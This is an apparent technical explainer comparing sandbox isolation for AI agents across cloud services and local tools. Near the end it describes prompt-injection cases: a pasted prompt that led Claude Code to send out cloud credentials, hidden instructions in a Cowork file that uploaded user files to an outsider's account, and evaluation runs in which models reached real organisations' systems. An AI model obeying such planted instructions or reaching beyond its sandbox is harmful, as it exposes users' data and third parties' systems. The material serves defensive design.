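Windows 365 has no maximum session length, which is useful for long jobs. An agent can keep its Cloud PC while it waits for something else by sending a trivial request, such as asking for the screen size, at least every 30 minutes. But an operator who follows Trail of Bits' advice to limit running time has to set that limit in the agent's program. The agent also needs to save its progress elsewhere during long sessions, because Microsoft resets the Cloud PC if a session ends unexpectedly, and any work stored only on it is lost.

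### Staying logged in

A website usually recognises a logged-in browser by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. Anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account without knowing the password. A sandbox that starts clean every time has no cookies, so someone has to log in again for each session.

AgentCore Browser can save cookies and other website data in a browser profile. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes logging in once, saving the session to a profile, and starting later sessions from it. AWS saves the profile only when the developer's program asks it to, and each save overwrites the previous version. Sessions already running don't pick up the change. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) claims that profiles cut set-up time from minutes to tens of seconds for customers who run hundreds or thousands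 of sessions a day.

Profiles partly undo the benefit of a clean start. If a hostile page stores something harmful in the browser's data and the program then saves the session, the next session loads it too. It's safer to save the profile immediately after logging in and use AWS's read-only mode from then on. Many sessions can use one profile at the same time, but they all send the same login cookie, so if one logs out, the website may log out the rest. Starting several sandboxes from one snapshot creates a similar problem.

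Microsoft instead gives each agent its own account in Entra, the company's identity service. The agent signs in afresh when it gets a Cloud PC. Microsoft ties the login tokens to that Cloud PC, so a thief can't use them on another machine, and the reset removes all credentials. This is a cleaner design than storing cookies, but it only works with systems that accept the agent's account, and the supplier's website in the example probably doesn't.

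For a site like that, a person can take over and log in. AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* shows how a developer can turn off automation while someone types a password, so the agent doesn't see it. AgentCore's mouse-and-keyboard interface can take screenshots without going through CDP, so the developer's program should not use that interface until the person has finished. Session recordings also need checking because they can include user actions and network traffic.

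Microsoft also lets a person take control of a Cloud PC, enter credentials and hand control back to the agent. In either product, the agent is then logged in and can do whatever the account allows. If the person used their own account, the website records the agent's actions under that person's name.

Anthropic advises developers to avoid giving the model access to account logins. That would rule out the invoice job and many other tasks people want these agents for. A reasonable compromise is to ask the supplier for a separate account that can view invoices but can't place orders or change payment details. Anthropic also recommends limiting internet access to an approved list of domains, which is easy for this job because the browser needs little more than the supplier's website. It's much harder for an agent that does open-ended research, since nobody can list in advance all the sites it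 will need.

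## What do hosted agent services use?

A company that wants its agents to run code can build a sandbox from the parts described so far or rent one. The provider of a rented sandbox handles much of the maintenance and also chooses the isolation boundary. Product names are a poor guide to that choice, because a "sandbox" may be a microVM, a gVisor process or an ordinary container, and some services that advertise containers run each one in a virtual machine.

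### AWS Lambda MicroVMs

In June 2026, AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs, which gives each user session or agent its own Firecracker microVM, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026). AWS designed its older service, Lambda Functions, to run code in response to events such as web requests, not for long sessions. A Lambda MicroVM keeps its memory, files and running processes between requests, so the spreadsheet agent could load the sales figures once and answer follow-up questions an hour later.

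The developer supplies the application and a Dockerfile, which lists the commands for building a container image. AWS builds the image and starts every session from a snapshot of the finished application. Each session gets its own web address, and the developer's program attaches a short-lived token to each request. According to AWS's developer guide, customers choose which ports accept connections and whether outgoing traffic goes to the public internet or their own private network. Programs in a session can install system packages and mount file systems because they run in a full Linux guest.

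AWS limits each microVM to 16 vCPUs, 32 GB of memory, 32 GB of disk and eight hours of total runtime. An agent with a longer job has to save its work elsewhere and continue in a new session. At launch the service was available in five AWS regions and only on ARM processors, so a tool built only for Intel and AMD processors won't run on it directly. That could rule out some older commercial software, though common Python packages generally have ARM versions.

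AWS customers choose a baseline size, and the microVM can use up to four times that amount when it's busy. They pay the baseline rate while it runs, plus a charge for anything it uses above the baseline. This suits agents, which often wait for the model and then need a lot of processing power for a short time. For example, a microVM with a baseline of two vCPUs could use eight while it compiles a program. AWS also charges less while an idle microVM is suspended.

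AWS claims that users share neither a kernel nor any resources. Each guest does have its own kernel, but the claim about resources is too strong if these microVMs share servers, as the ones behind Lambda Functions do.

Lambda MicroVMs can also provide the sandbox for an agent that runs somewhere else. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the model and the agent loop, the program that passes the model's requests to its tools. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes how the tool calls run in a microVM that the customer controls. The customer chooses the software and what the agent can reach on the network, and sensitive files can stay in the customer's own AWS account. But whatever the model reads from those files still goes to Anthropic, because the model needs the tools' output to continue.

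### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Lambda MicroVMs replaces the customer's servers, but many companies already run containers on rented EC2 machines, using EKS (AWS's hosted Kubernetes) or ECS (its own container manager). For a long time they had no easy way to give each pod a virtual machine. AWS's *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers* demonstrated one method, using Kata on bare-metal servers. The Stack, a technology news site, called Microsoft's equivalent on AKS rather more straightforward. In 2026, nested virtualisation gave AWS customers a second method, but only on three families of Intel machines.

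Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched in November 2026, needs neither bare metal nor nested virtualization. AWS describes it as a building block that gives each container, pod or task (the ECS equivalent of a pod) a hardware-isolated virtual machine. On EKS, customers turn it on with the `runtimeClassName` field, which also selects a sandbox on AKS.

InfoQ calls each sandbox a Firecracker microVM. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) attributes the boundary to the Nitro hypervisor and doesn't mention Firecracker. Both can be right if Firecracker is the VMM and Nitro takes the place of KVM. The customer's EC2 machine, called the parent, launches the sandboxes and supplies their processors, memory, and input and output. The Nitro hypervisor then runs each sandbox next to the parent instead of inside it. As with Microsoft's direct virtualisation,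 which this closely resembles, the customer has no second hypervisor to maintain. The parent probably still handles some of the sandboxes' device requests, so customers should keep patching it.

On EKS and ECS, the feature has two modes:

- **Isolated mode** protects the parent and the neighbouring workloads from a compromised sandbox. This is the protection most agent services need.
- **Confidential mode** also protects the sandbox from the parent's administrators. Before a key service releases a secret, it can require attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software the sandbox is running.

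If the owner of the sales spreadsheet doesn't want the agent service's staff to read it, the owner could encrypt the file and have a key service release the key only to a sandbox that proves, through attestation, that it is running the approved software. Attestation doesn't check the agent's decisions, though. If a cell contains a prompt injection and the network is open, the agent can still send the decrypted figures to someone else.

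The limits mostly affect large or specialised workloads. Sandboxes can't use a GPU through passthrough, each vCPU supports at most five sandboxes, and only half the compute is usable on machines with SMT. The halving probably reflects AWS's existing rule that EC2 customers never share a core at the same time. AWS doesn't charge extra for the feature, but customers pay for the whole EC2 machine, including the half they can't use. Graviton machines, which don't have SMT, are the obvious choice for a busy service if its software runs on ARM.

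AWS claims near-native performance, which is plausible for computation and memory access because there is no second hypervisor to slow them down. Builds also depend on the disk, so a team whose agents mostly compile software should time its own.

Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the feature because Nitro has been in production for almost a decade. AWS has indeed based every new EC2 machine type on Nitro since the start of 2018, but that record is for separating whole EC2 machines. The software that lets a parent create and manage its own sandboxes is new, and it's reasonable to expect some early flaws in it.

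### Google and the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project

GKE Sandbox, part of Google's hosted Kubernetes service (GKE), began as a hosted form of gVisor, and customers can now choose a microVM instead. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, the microVM option gives each pod its own virtual machine, with Cloud Hypervisor as the VMM. This virtual machine runs inside the machine the customer rents, so the customer needs a machine type that supports nested virtualization.

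Google states that the microVM option isolates code more strongly than gVisor. This carries some weight because Google created gVisor and has no obvious reason to rank it second. But Google's only argument is that each pod runs in a dedicated virtual machine, and the page includes no test results. It also doesn't cover how nesting affects the comparison, although gVisor's developers advise against nesting for their own KVM platform.

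gVisor is easier to use on GKE. It's available by default in Autopilot, the mode in which Google manages the machines, and it works with selected GPUs and with TPUs, Google's own AI processors. In clusters where customers manage the machines themselves, they can't select the microVM option in Google's web console and have to use the command line or the API. With either option, the cluster needs some machines without sandboxes for Google's own system programs.

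By default, pods on these machines can't reach other Google Cloud services or the cluster's metadata. That's a useful precaution for agents, since cloud metadata services often provide credentials. A team whose agent needs a Google service, such as file storage, has to grant that access separately.

Google also recommends checking that a pod is in a sandbox by querying Kubernetes for the runtime assigned to it. This is more reliable than comparing kernel versions with `uname -r`, which isn't conclusive because a compromised sandbox can return any answer.

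GKE Sandbox isolates workloads, but an agent service also has to create sandboxes, keep their files between tasks and delete the sandboxes afterwards. Google's Agent Sandbox does this. The Stack describes it as a Kubernetes extension for managing isolated workloads that keep their state, and it can use gVisor or Kata for the isolation. The open-source version is a Kubernetes project, so teams can also run it on other clouds or their own servers.

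Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* shows that a team selects Kata or gVisor by setting `runtimeClassName` in the pod's definition. If the team omits it, Kubernetes uses its default runtime, usually runc, and the agent runs in an ordinary container, so installing Agent Sandbox doesn't by itself guarantee a strong boundary.

AWS Labs, which publishes open-source projects from AWS, sets out these levels in its guide to running Agent Sandbox on EKS. The guide offers runc and gVisor and lists Kata with Firecracker as a future option. According to the guide, the first gVisor pod on each machine takes about 60 to 90 seconds to start. gVisor itself starts in a fraction of a second, so most of that time presumably goes into preparing the machine. For a service that adds machines whenever demand rises, this delay would matter far more than any difference in startup time between gVisor and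 a microVM.

Weissman and colleagues demonstrated hardware side-channel leaks against Firecracker, so the guide is less reliable when it says that Kata with Firecracker also protects against hardware side channels.

### Microsoft

Azure Container Apps is Microsoft's service for running containers without managing servers. Its Sandboxes feature resembles Lambda MicroVMs. A sandbox usually starts in under a second, from a pool that Microsoft has prepared in advance. The customer can suspend it with its memory intact or keep only its disk. Customers can also create several sandboxes from one snapshot, which brings the problems with duplicate keys and random numbers described earlier.

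Accounts differ on whether the feature has left preview. As of June 2026, Microsoft still described it as a preview in its documentation, and warned that customers might have to recreate their sandboxes for a later release and that the programming interface could change. A company should confirm the feature's current status with Microsoft before planning a production service around it.

The same documentation describes a "secure boundary" for each sandbox but doesn't name a hypervisor. InfoQ reports that each sandbox runs in its own microVM, which is plausible because Microsoft already isolates pods on AKS that way. Written confirmation from Microsoft would still be better.

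The largest sandbox listed has two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and 40 GB of disk. This is plenty for the spreadsheet script but tight for an agent that runs a browser and a compiler together. Microsoft includes egress control, which lets customers allow or block outside addresses by domain name or address range. Customers can also attach storage that several sandboxes share. This makes it easy to pass files between agents, but a compromised agent could use it to plant a harmful file for the next one.

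With Microsoft's Foundry Hosted Agents, which entered preview in November 2025, a developer packages a whole agent as a container image and Microsoft runs it. If the agent also runs model-written scripts in its own container, the scripts share that container with the agent's program and any credentials it holds. Running the scripts in a separate sandbox avoids this, whatever boundary Microsoft puts around the agent.

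### Anthropic and OpenAI

The gVisor containers behind claude.ai keep files for only one session. Anthropic acknowledges in its May 2026 account that this limits what Claude can do, because Claude has no permanent workspace and no access to files on the user's computer. But an attacker who takes over the container finds little there, and anything left behind disappears when the session ends.

Anthropic says that gVisor and seccomp had been withstanding well-resourced attackers since long before agents existed. Its engineers so spent their review time on the newer parts they had built around gVisor, such as network settings and how internal services identify each other. This division of work is sensible as long as someone keeps gVisor up to date.

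OpenAI's isolation method is less clear. Its developer guide to Code Interpreter, the tool that lets OpenAI's models run Python, has described each "container" as a sandboxed virtual machine, without naming the hypervisor. In 2024, OpenAI also wrote that it used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks on its research systems. Those systems are separate from ChatGPT, which may run users' code differently. OpenAI could also use both technologies together, since gVisor often runs inside a rented virtual machine.

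### E2B, Modal, Vercel, Fly.io and Cloudflare

Several smaller companies rent out sandboxes, either as their main product or alongside their hosting services. E2B and Vercel use Firecracker. Fly.io, which has long turned customers' container images into Firecracker microVMs, introduced Sprites in January 2026. A Sprite is a Linux virtual machine that keeps its files between sessions, so an agent can return to a half-finished project without installing everything again. Modal built its sandboxes on gVisor. It also rents out GPUs, and gVisor, unlike Firecracker, can share them with a sandbox.

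Cloudflare made its Sandboxes and the Containers service they run on generally available on 13 April 2026 (Cloudflare, *Containers and Sandboxes are now generally available*, 2026). A developer requests a sandbox by name. Cloudflare starts it if necessary, puts it to sleep when it's idle and wakes it for the next request. Figma, an early customer, uses Containers to run code written by its users and by agents.

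Cloudflare's sandboxes use virtual machine isolation, although the name "Containers" suggests a shared kernel. According to Cloudflare's 2025 architecture documentation, each container instance runs in its own virtual machine. The April notice doesn't specify the boundary, and the documentation doesn't make clear how many devices each guest has or how Cloudflare confines the VMM.

Cloudflare's handling of passwords and access keys is worth copying. Its launch post describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to outgoing requests. Suppose the spreadsheet agent needs figures from a private company database. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy recognises the destination and adds it. A hostile script could misuse the connection while the sandbox is running, but it couldn't steal the key and use it later from another computer.

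### The larger services side by side

The table covers services whose boundary is reasonably well documented. "None listed" means that the provider's sizes or features don't include a GPU.

| Service | Boundary | How a sandbox starts | Longest session | GPU support | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM | From a snapshot | 8 hours | None listed | ARM only, 16 vCPUs and 32 GB of memory |
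| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | MicroVM on the Nitro hypervisor | The customer's EC2 machine launches it | The customer decides | No passthrough | Five per vCPU, and half the compute with SMT |
| GKE Sandbox with gVisor | gVisor | Kubernetes starts a pod | The customer decides | Selected GPUs and TPUs | Some Linux features missing |
| GKE Sandbox with microVMs | Nested virtual machine | Kubernetes starts a pod | The customer decides | None listed | Needs nested virtualisation |
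| Azure Container Apps Sandboxes | MicroVM, according to InfoQ | From a prepared pool or a snapshot | The customer decides | None listed | In preview as of June 2026, 2 cores and 4 GB of memory |
| claude.ai | gVisor | A new container for each session | One session | None listed | No permanent workspace |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | A virtual machine for each container | On request, or by waking from sleep | Not specified | None listed | Sleeps when idle |

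AWS's and Microsoft's hosted browser and desktop services are separate products with their own limits.

### Why did each company choose its boundary?

Most of these companies adapted something they already ran. AWS had used Firecracker in Lambda for years before it offered Lambda MicroVMs, and Nitro Sandboxes extends the hypervisor that already separates EC2 machines. Google already had gVisor. Techzine notes that Google and Microsoft had also supported nested virtualisation for longer than AWS. This gave them a simple way to offer a virtual machine for each pod. AWS had less nested virtualisation to build on, which may be one reason it developed a method that avoids nesting.

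Among the smaller companies, Vercel was also already using Firecracker to build customers' websites, and Fly.io was using it to host customers' applications. IBM uses Kata for its Cloud Shell and its software-building service because both run untrusted code for many customers at once, its cloud chief technology officer told The Stack. Running an agent's scripts presents much the same problem, so a company that had solved it for build jobs could reuse the solution.

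A company has good reasons to reuse a familiar system, because its engineers know how it fails and already have the tools to update and monitor it. The choice therefore often reflects the company's history more than a fresh comparison of the alternatives. If AWS had written gVisor and Google had written Firecracker, each might well be using its own system in its products today.

### Does wide use show that a boundary is strong?

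AWS says Firecracker supports more than 15 trillion Lambda function calls a month. That's excellent evidence of reliability, because a fault that affected one call in a billion would occur 15,000 times a month. It's weaker evidence of security, because nearly all those calls run ordinary code that wasn't written to escape the VM, and nobody outside AWS knows how many skilled attackers have tried.

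Large providers also add other protections around the isolation boundary. Anthropic keeps claude.ai's containers on isolated infrastructure, and AWS controls which customers share a processor core. Another company can install the same version of gVisor or Firecracker without these protections. The self-hosted edition of E2B that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested ran Firecracker as root, so the claim "we use Firecracker, like AWS" would have been true but misleading.

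Many hosted agent services depend on KVM, whichever VMM they use, so a serious flaw in KVM could affect several providers at once. A company that rents from two of them for safety may find that both need the same emergency update.

A hosted service's adoption of an isolation technology rules out some worries about it. A company that runs strangers' code next to its other customers has a lot to lose if the boundary fails, so its choice is stronger evidence than a marketing endorsement. Using such isolation also sets the provider apart from much of the industry. In *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, an essay published by Fly.io, a former security consultant recalls that "nothing" was the most common isolation mechanism among technology companies.

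A provider's account of what went wrong is more useful than its choice of technology. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. This is one company's account, and it wouldn't include an escape that nobody noticed. But Anthropic had little to gain from publishing the failure, and few other providers have said as much about theirs.

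## What can isolate an agent on a user's own computer?

People run agents on their own computers so that the agents can use the files, compilers, databases and logins already set up there. Any sandbox takes away some of that convenience, and if it takes away too much, people turn it off. The choice of technology is also narrower than for a hosted agent, because Firecracker doesn't run on macOS or Windows. A virtual machine on those systems has to use the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies.

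Many people use no sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers and security staff, and found that 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 ran the agent in a sandbox and 35 had never tried one, usually because they had never considered it. The survey was small and informal, and Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among ordinary users. But seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some may have been using one without counting it.

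### Claude Code: rules on ordinary processes

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files, run shell commands or access the network. Users approved nearly everything, so Anthropic added a sandbox that relies on the operating system's controls. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which attaches rules to a process and has the kernel block whatever they forbid. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a process in its own namespaces.

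Suppose the user asks Claude Code to analyse the sales spreadsheet. The script runs on the user's own kernel, with the copy of Python already on the laptop. It can read the spreadsheet and save a chart in the project folder without a permission prompt. By default, the sandbox blocks it from changing files elsewhere or fetching an exchange rate. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure safety, but fewer prompts should help people pay attention to the ones that remain.

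The default rules let a script read files outside the project, which may include the user's keys and passwords. The network block stops the script from sending them anywhere, but that protection weakens if the user allows network access to install a package. It's safer to also hide folders such as `~/.aws`, where Amazon's command-line tools keep credentials.

A program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. This lets the user run a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can also let a harmful command run outside it. The sandbox also has to be in place before a project can run code. Outsiders reported three flaws that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up and ran a command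 it found there. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore those settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine on the desktop

Anthropic couldn't expect the typical Cowork user to judge a shell command, so it wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on the user's approval. The first version of Cowork ran in a full Linux virtual machine. It used Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and, on Windows, the Host Compute Service (HCS), which manages Hyper-V virtual machines.

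The user's passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. For each shared folder, the user can choose read-only access, full access, or permission to write but not delete. The last option guards against accidental deletion, which is common, although the agent could presumably still overwrite a file's contents. Cowork also has to follow any symbolic link to its destination before checking whether the agent may open the file there. Otherwise, a link inside a shared folder could give access to a file outside it.

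At first, Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside could grant an exception, so neither a prompt injection nor a careless click could make a command run outside the sandbox. But any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't help fix the problem because it ran inside the same machine.

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine crashes, Claude can still talk to the user and help find the cause. The scripts Claude writes still run on a separate kernel, and the virtual machine controls which files and network addresses they can reach. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the guest kernel, so they keep working even if the agent gains root in the virtual machine.

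Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, which seems fair as long as the loop cannot run the model's commands on the host. But the loop now runs on the host and reads output from a possibly hostile guest, so a bug in how it handles that output matters more than before.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which connect the model to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and some needed to reach programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs. An agent connected to a powerful local server can therefore affect the laptop without escaping the virtual machine, so the choice of servers matters as much as the choice of shared folders. The virtual machine also did not prevent a data leak through an internet address that Cowork was allowed to contact.

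### Docker Sandboxes: a microVM for building containers

An agent that builds containers needs a Docker daemon, the background program that manages them. Access to the user's own daemon also gives the agent a powerful route to the host. The agent could instead use a second daemon inside a container, but Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) points out that this requires elevated privileges, which weaken the container's isolation.

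Docker Sandboxes gives each agent session a microVM with its own kernel and Docker daemon, so the agent can build images and start test services without reaching the user's daemon. The user decides beforehand which folders, network addresses and secrets the agent can use, and the sandbox supplies credentials from outside the microVM.

Docker wrote its own VMM for Docker Sandboxes instead of adapting one designed for Linux. The VMM uses Apple's Hypervisor framework on a Mac, the Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux, so users get the same sandbox on all three systems. However, the VMM is new and has had much less scrutiny than Firecracker. Docker Sandboxes is also closed-source, so outsiders can't easily examine the code that emulates its devices. In Anthropic's experience, the components that failed were the new ones it had built itself, which is a reason for some caution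 about Docker's VMM.

Docker says its sandboxes start fast enough that speed is no reason to avoid them, but it provides no measurements. Elsewhere, it says that a microVM can start "in seconds" and warns readers not to apply Firecracker's figures to its product. Docker also overstates its case when it says that users can delete a sandbox with nothing to undo on the host, because deleting the microVM doesn't restore files the agent changed in a shared project folder.

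### SideKernel and the libkrun tools

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for Macs that Prasakis designed to address complaints from the survey's 33 current and former sandbox users. The two most common complaints, each from eight users, were about setting up the environment from scratch and getting network ports to work. Seven users complained about sharing files, and only four said the sandbox was slow.

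When the user starts SideKernel in a project folder, it goes through these steps:

1. A VMM written in Swift uses Apple's Virtualization framework to boot a small Linux kernel from the Kata project, with Ubuntu's files.
2. The first program in the guest, written in Rust, mounts the project folder from the host. It communicates with the VMM through a direct virtual socket.
3. The user starts Claude Code in the guest, with the skills and plugins SideKernel has copied from the host.
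4. When Claude Code contacts the model, a proxy on the host adds the login credentials, which normally never enter the guest.

The agent can request a file from another folder, and the user approves the request on the Mac. When the agent starts a test website, SideKernel automatically makes the site's port available on the Mac. This is convenient, but a hostile agent could expose a harmful service in the same way, a risk Prasakis accepts. The user can block all network traffic except the connection to Claude, but can't yet make exceptions for other sites.

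SideKernel starts a new microVM for each session but can save installed packages and settings for later ones. The command for saving them runs inside the guest, so a compromised agent might be able to plant something that the next session loads.

Prasakis then tested whether five sandboxes had built-in ways to do 23 common tasks.

| Tasks | Docker Sandboxes | SideKernel | Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru (each) |
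|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files (9) | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Networking (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting up the environment (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| All tasks (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 |

SideKernel did best at file sharing because it was the only one that supported copying and pasting between the Mac and a Claude session. Only Docker listed the sites a sandbox had contacted, and it also let users store their own secrets. Microsandbox, which uses libkrun, could forward ports and copy files, but the user had to specify the ports before starting the sandbox. None of the five notified programs in the guest when a file changed on the host, which can break tools that rebuild a project after every edit.

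The totals count features equally and don't measure how quickly a sandbox starts, how much memory it uses or how hard it is to escape from. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The tie with Docker is therefore good evidence that one developer can make a microVM convenient on a Mac, but it doesn't indicate that SideKernel and Docker are equally secure.

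### What do Microsoft Execution Containers enforce?

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a software library that lets developers set rules for an agent's access to files, the network and the screen. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists process isolation and session isolation as features of the first preview, and microVMs that use the hypervisor as a future feature. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* described MXC as "hypervisor-backed", but that isn't true of its default setup.

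MXC can apply its rules through several kinds of sandbox, which Microsoft calls backends. The table shows the main ones and their status before the first stable release.

| Backend | What confines the agent | Uses a hypervisor | Status in the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container, the Windows default | Windows access rules | No | Stable |
| Isolation session | A separate Windows user account | No | Experimental |
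| Windows Sandbox | A temporary Windows virtual machine | Yes | Experimental |
| Hyperlight or Nanvix | A very small virtual machine | Yes | Experimental |
| Bubblewrap, the Linux default | Linux namespaces | No | Stable |
| Seatbelt, the macOS default | macOS access rules | No | Stable |

The Windows default uses AppContainer, which restricts what a process can access. Microsoft's *Public Preview : Improve Win32 app security via app isolation* (2023) distinguishes AppContainers from Windows Sandbox, which depends on virtualisation.

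*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces how the June version of MXC starts a program this way. MXC first creates a sandbox identity separate from the user's. It then starts the program suspended, with that identity and fresh environment variables, so that passwords stored in the parent program's variables don't carry over. Before letting the program run, it attaches limits on actions such as reading the clipboard or controlling other windows.

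When the spreadsheet script opens a file, the Windows kernel checks whether the sandbox's identity has permission. On some versions of Windows, MXC grants that permission by editing the access rules on the real files, and must reverse the changes afterwards. On newer versions, it can pass the whole policy to Windows in one call, which Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* still labels experimental. If the script doesn't need a window, MXC can also block its calls to the part of the kernel that handles graphics. The script still shares the rest of the kernel with the user's other programs.

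Network rules need testing before anyone relies on them. Holmwood found code that set firewall rules for a single sandbox, but in a later preview Microsoft still listed filtering by host as unsupported on Windows.

Session isolation goes further by running the agent under its own Windows account. The agent can't read the user's profile or saved secrets by default, and the user has to share each folder explicitly. Holmwood found a temporary filter that blocked sharing of whole drives and important system folders, because sharing a folder also shared everything inside it. This isolation still relies on Windows accounts rather than a separate kernel.

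Microsoft warned during the preview that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of its policies were too permissive. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's public notes on the project, reports that Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026 and published the first stable version the next day. The virtual machine backends remained experimental, and removing the warning didn't change how any backend worked. The notes therefore recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not determined attackers, which is sensible until someone tests the stable version independently.

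The local sandbox for GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, uses MXC. GitHub (2026) launched it in preview as an option that the user turns on with a command during a session, and it left preview in October. According to GitHub's notes, it restricts processes and files without a virtual machine. It therefore lacks the protection of Hyper-V, which a user could easily assume it has after reading that Copilot runs in a Microsoft "execution container".

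### What does a second kernel cost on a laptop?

A process sandbox starts almost as quickly as an ordinary program, and the agent can use the tools already on the computer. On a Mac, the agent can also test Mac applications, which it can't do in SideKernel because SideKernel's guest runs Linux. But a kernel flaw like Copy Fail can expose the whole laptop.

A virtual machine reduces that risk, but the guest needs its own memory. The 4 GiB that some hosted services give each agent would take a quarter of a 16 GiB laptop's memory. A smaller guest needs much less. According to the documentation in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, MXC's Nanvix backend needs about 100 milliseconds to start and 100 MB of memory, but Nanvix supports fewer programs than Linux does. In a development environment, having to share files with the guest and install tools again may bother users more than the start-up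 time.

It's hard to say how much security the virtual machine adds over Seatbelt on a Mac, because Prasakis tested only microVM sandboxes.

### What can security software still see?

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' laptops. It checks programs, file changes and network connections for signs of an attack. If a script in a process sandbox starts an unexpected program, EDR can monitor that program like any other process on the computer.

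EDR on the host can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. When companies asked why, Anthropic explained that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps the monitoring software out. EDR detects only a single hypervisor process, whatever is running inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which may show how a script damaged the shared folder, but by then it's too late to stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that the logs are no substitute for live monitoring.

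Microsoft says an advantage of session isolation is that Windows records the agent's activity under the agent's own account, so security staff can tell it apart from the employee's. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes signals from its Defender and Purview security products. These features may matter more to a company that has to investigate every incident than to someone working alone.

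A company could install monitoring software inside the guest, but an agent that gained root there might turn it off or falsify its records. Logs from outside the guest are harder to tamper with. A network proxy on the host can record which addresses the agent contacts, and EDR may still notice changes in the shared folders, though neither shows which program in the guest was responsible.

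## What can still go wrong when the boundary holds?

A perfect kernel boundary would keep the spreadsheet script away from the host and from other customers' sandboxes. The script could still delete last year's figures from a folder it can write to, or send them to any website it is allowed to contact. Neither requires a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor, because the agent is using access that someone gave it.

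In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine work. The prompt also led Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic's defences in the model look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped this.

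### How files left Cowork

Code in Cowork's virtual machine can contact only the addresses on an allowlist, which has to include Anthropic's API because Cowork doesn't work without it. An outside party reported a way for files to leave through that approved address. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to someone else's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, and the user's files ended up in that account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the proxy that enforced the allowlist checked only the destination, so it let the upload through.

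Anthropic's fix was a proxy that reads requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check themselves, because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The proxy also blocks headers that could make those servers fetch something on the sandbox's behalf.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine, where an agent that gained root might be able to tamper with it. A proxy on the host would be harder to attack and could do the same job if each virtual machine had its own connection to it.

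Anthropic now describes the allowlist as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function the agent can reach there. It previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Allowing Anthropic's API meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. Many domains that agents need have the same problem. A code-hosting site, for example, lets people publish files as well as download libraries. Before approving a domain, an operator should ask what the agent could upload there, and to whose account.

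Services connected to the agent need the same scrutiny. An agent that can only read a database can do much less damage than one that can change live records. A service that has passed a security check can still return a document containing a prompt injection, and a remote service can change after the user has approved it. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed services with fake data first and inspecting their results before the model reads them. If a prompt injection leads the agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

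### Tests that reached real systems

AI companies measure their models' hacking skills by having them attack simulated networks, often without the usual safeguards. In 2026, several of these tests reached real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests involved Irregular, an outside company that builds test environments. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.

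The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a sandbox is offline. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped. Before the agent starts, an operator can do a simple version of the first check by running a script in the sandbox that tries to reach outside addresses.

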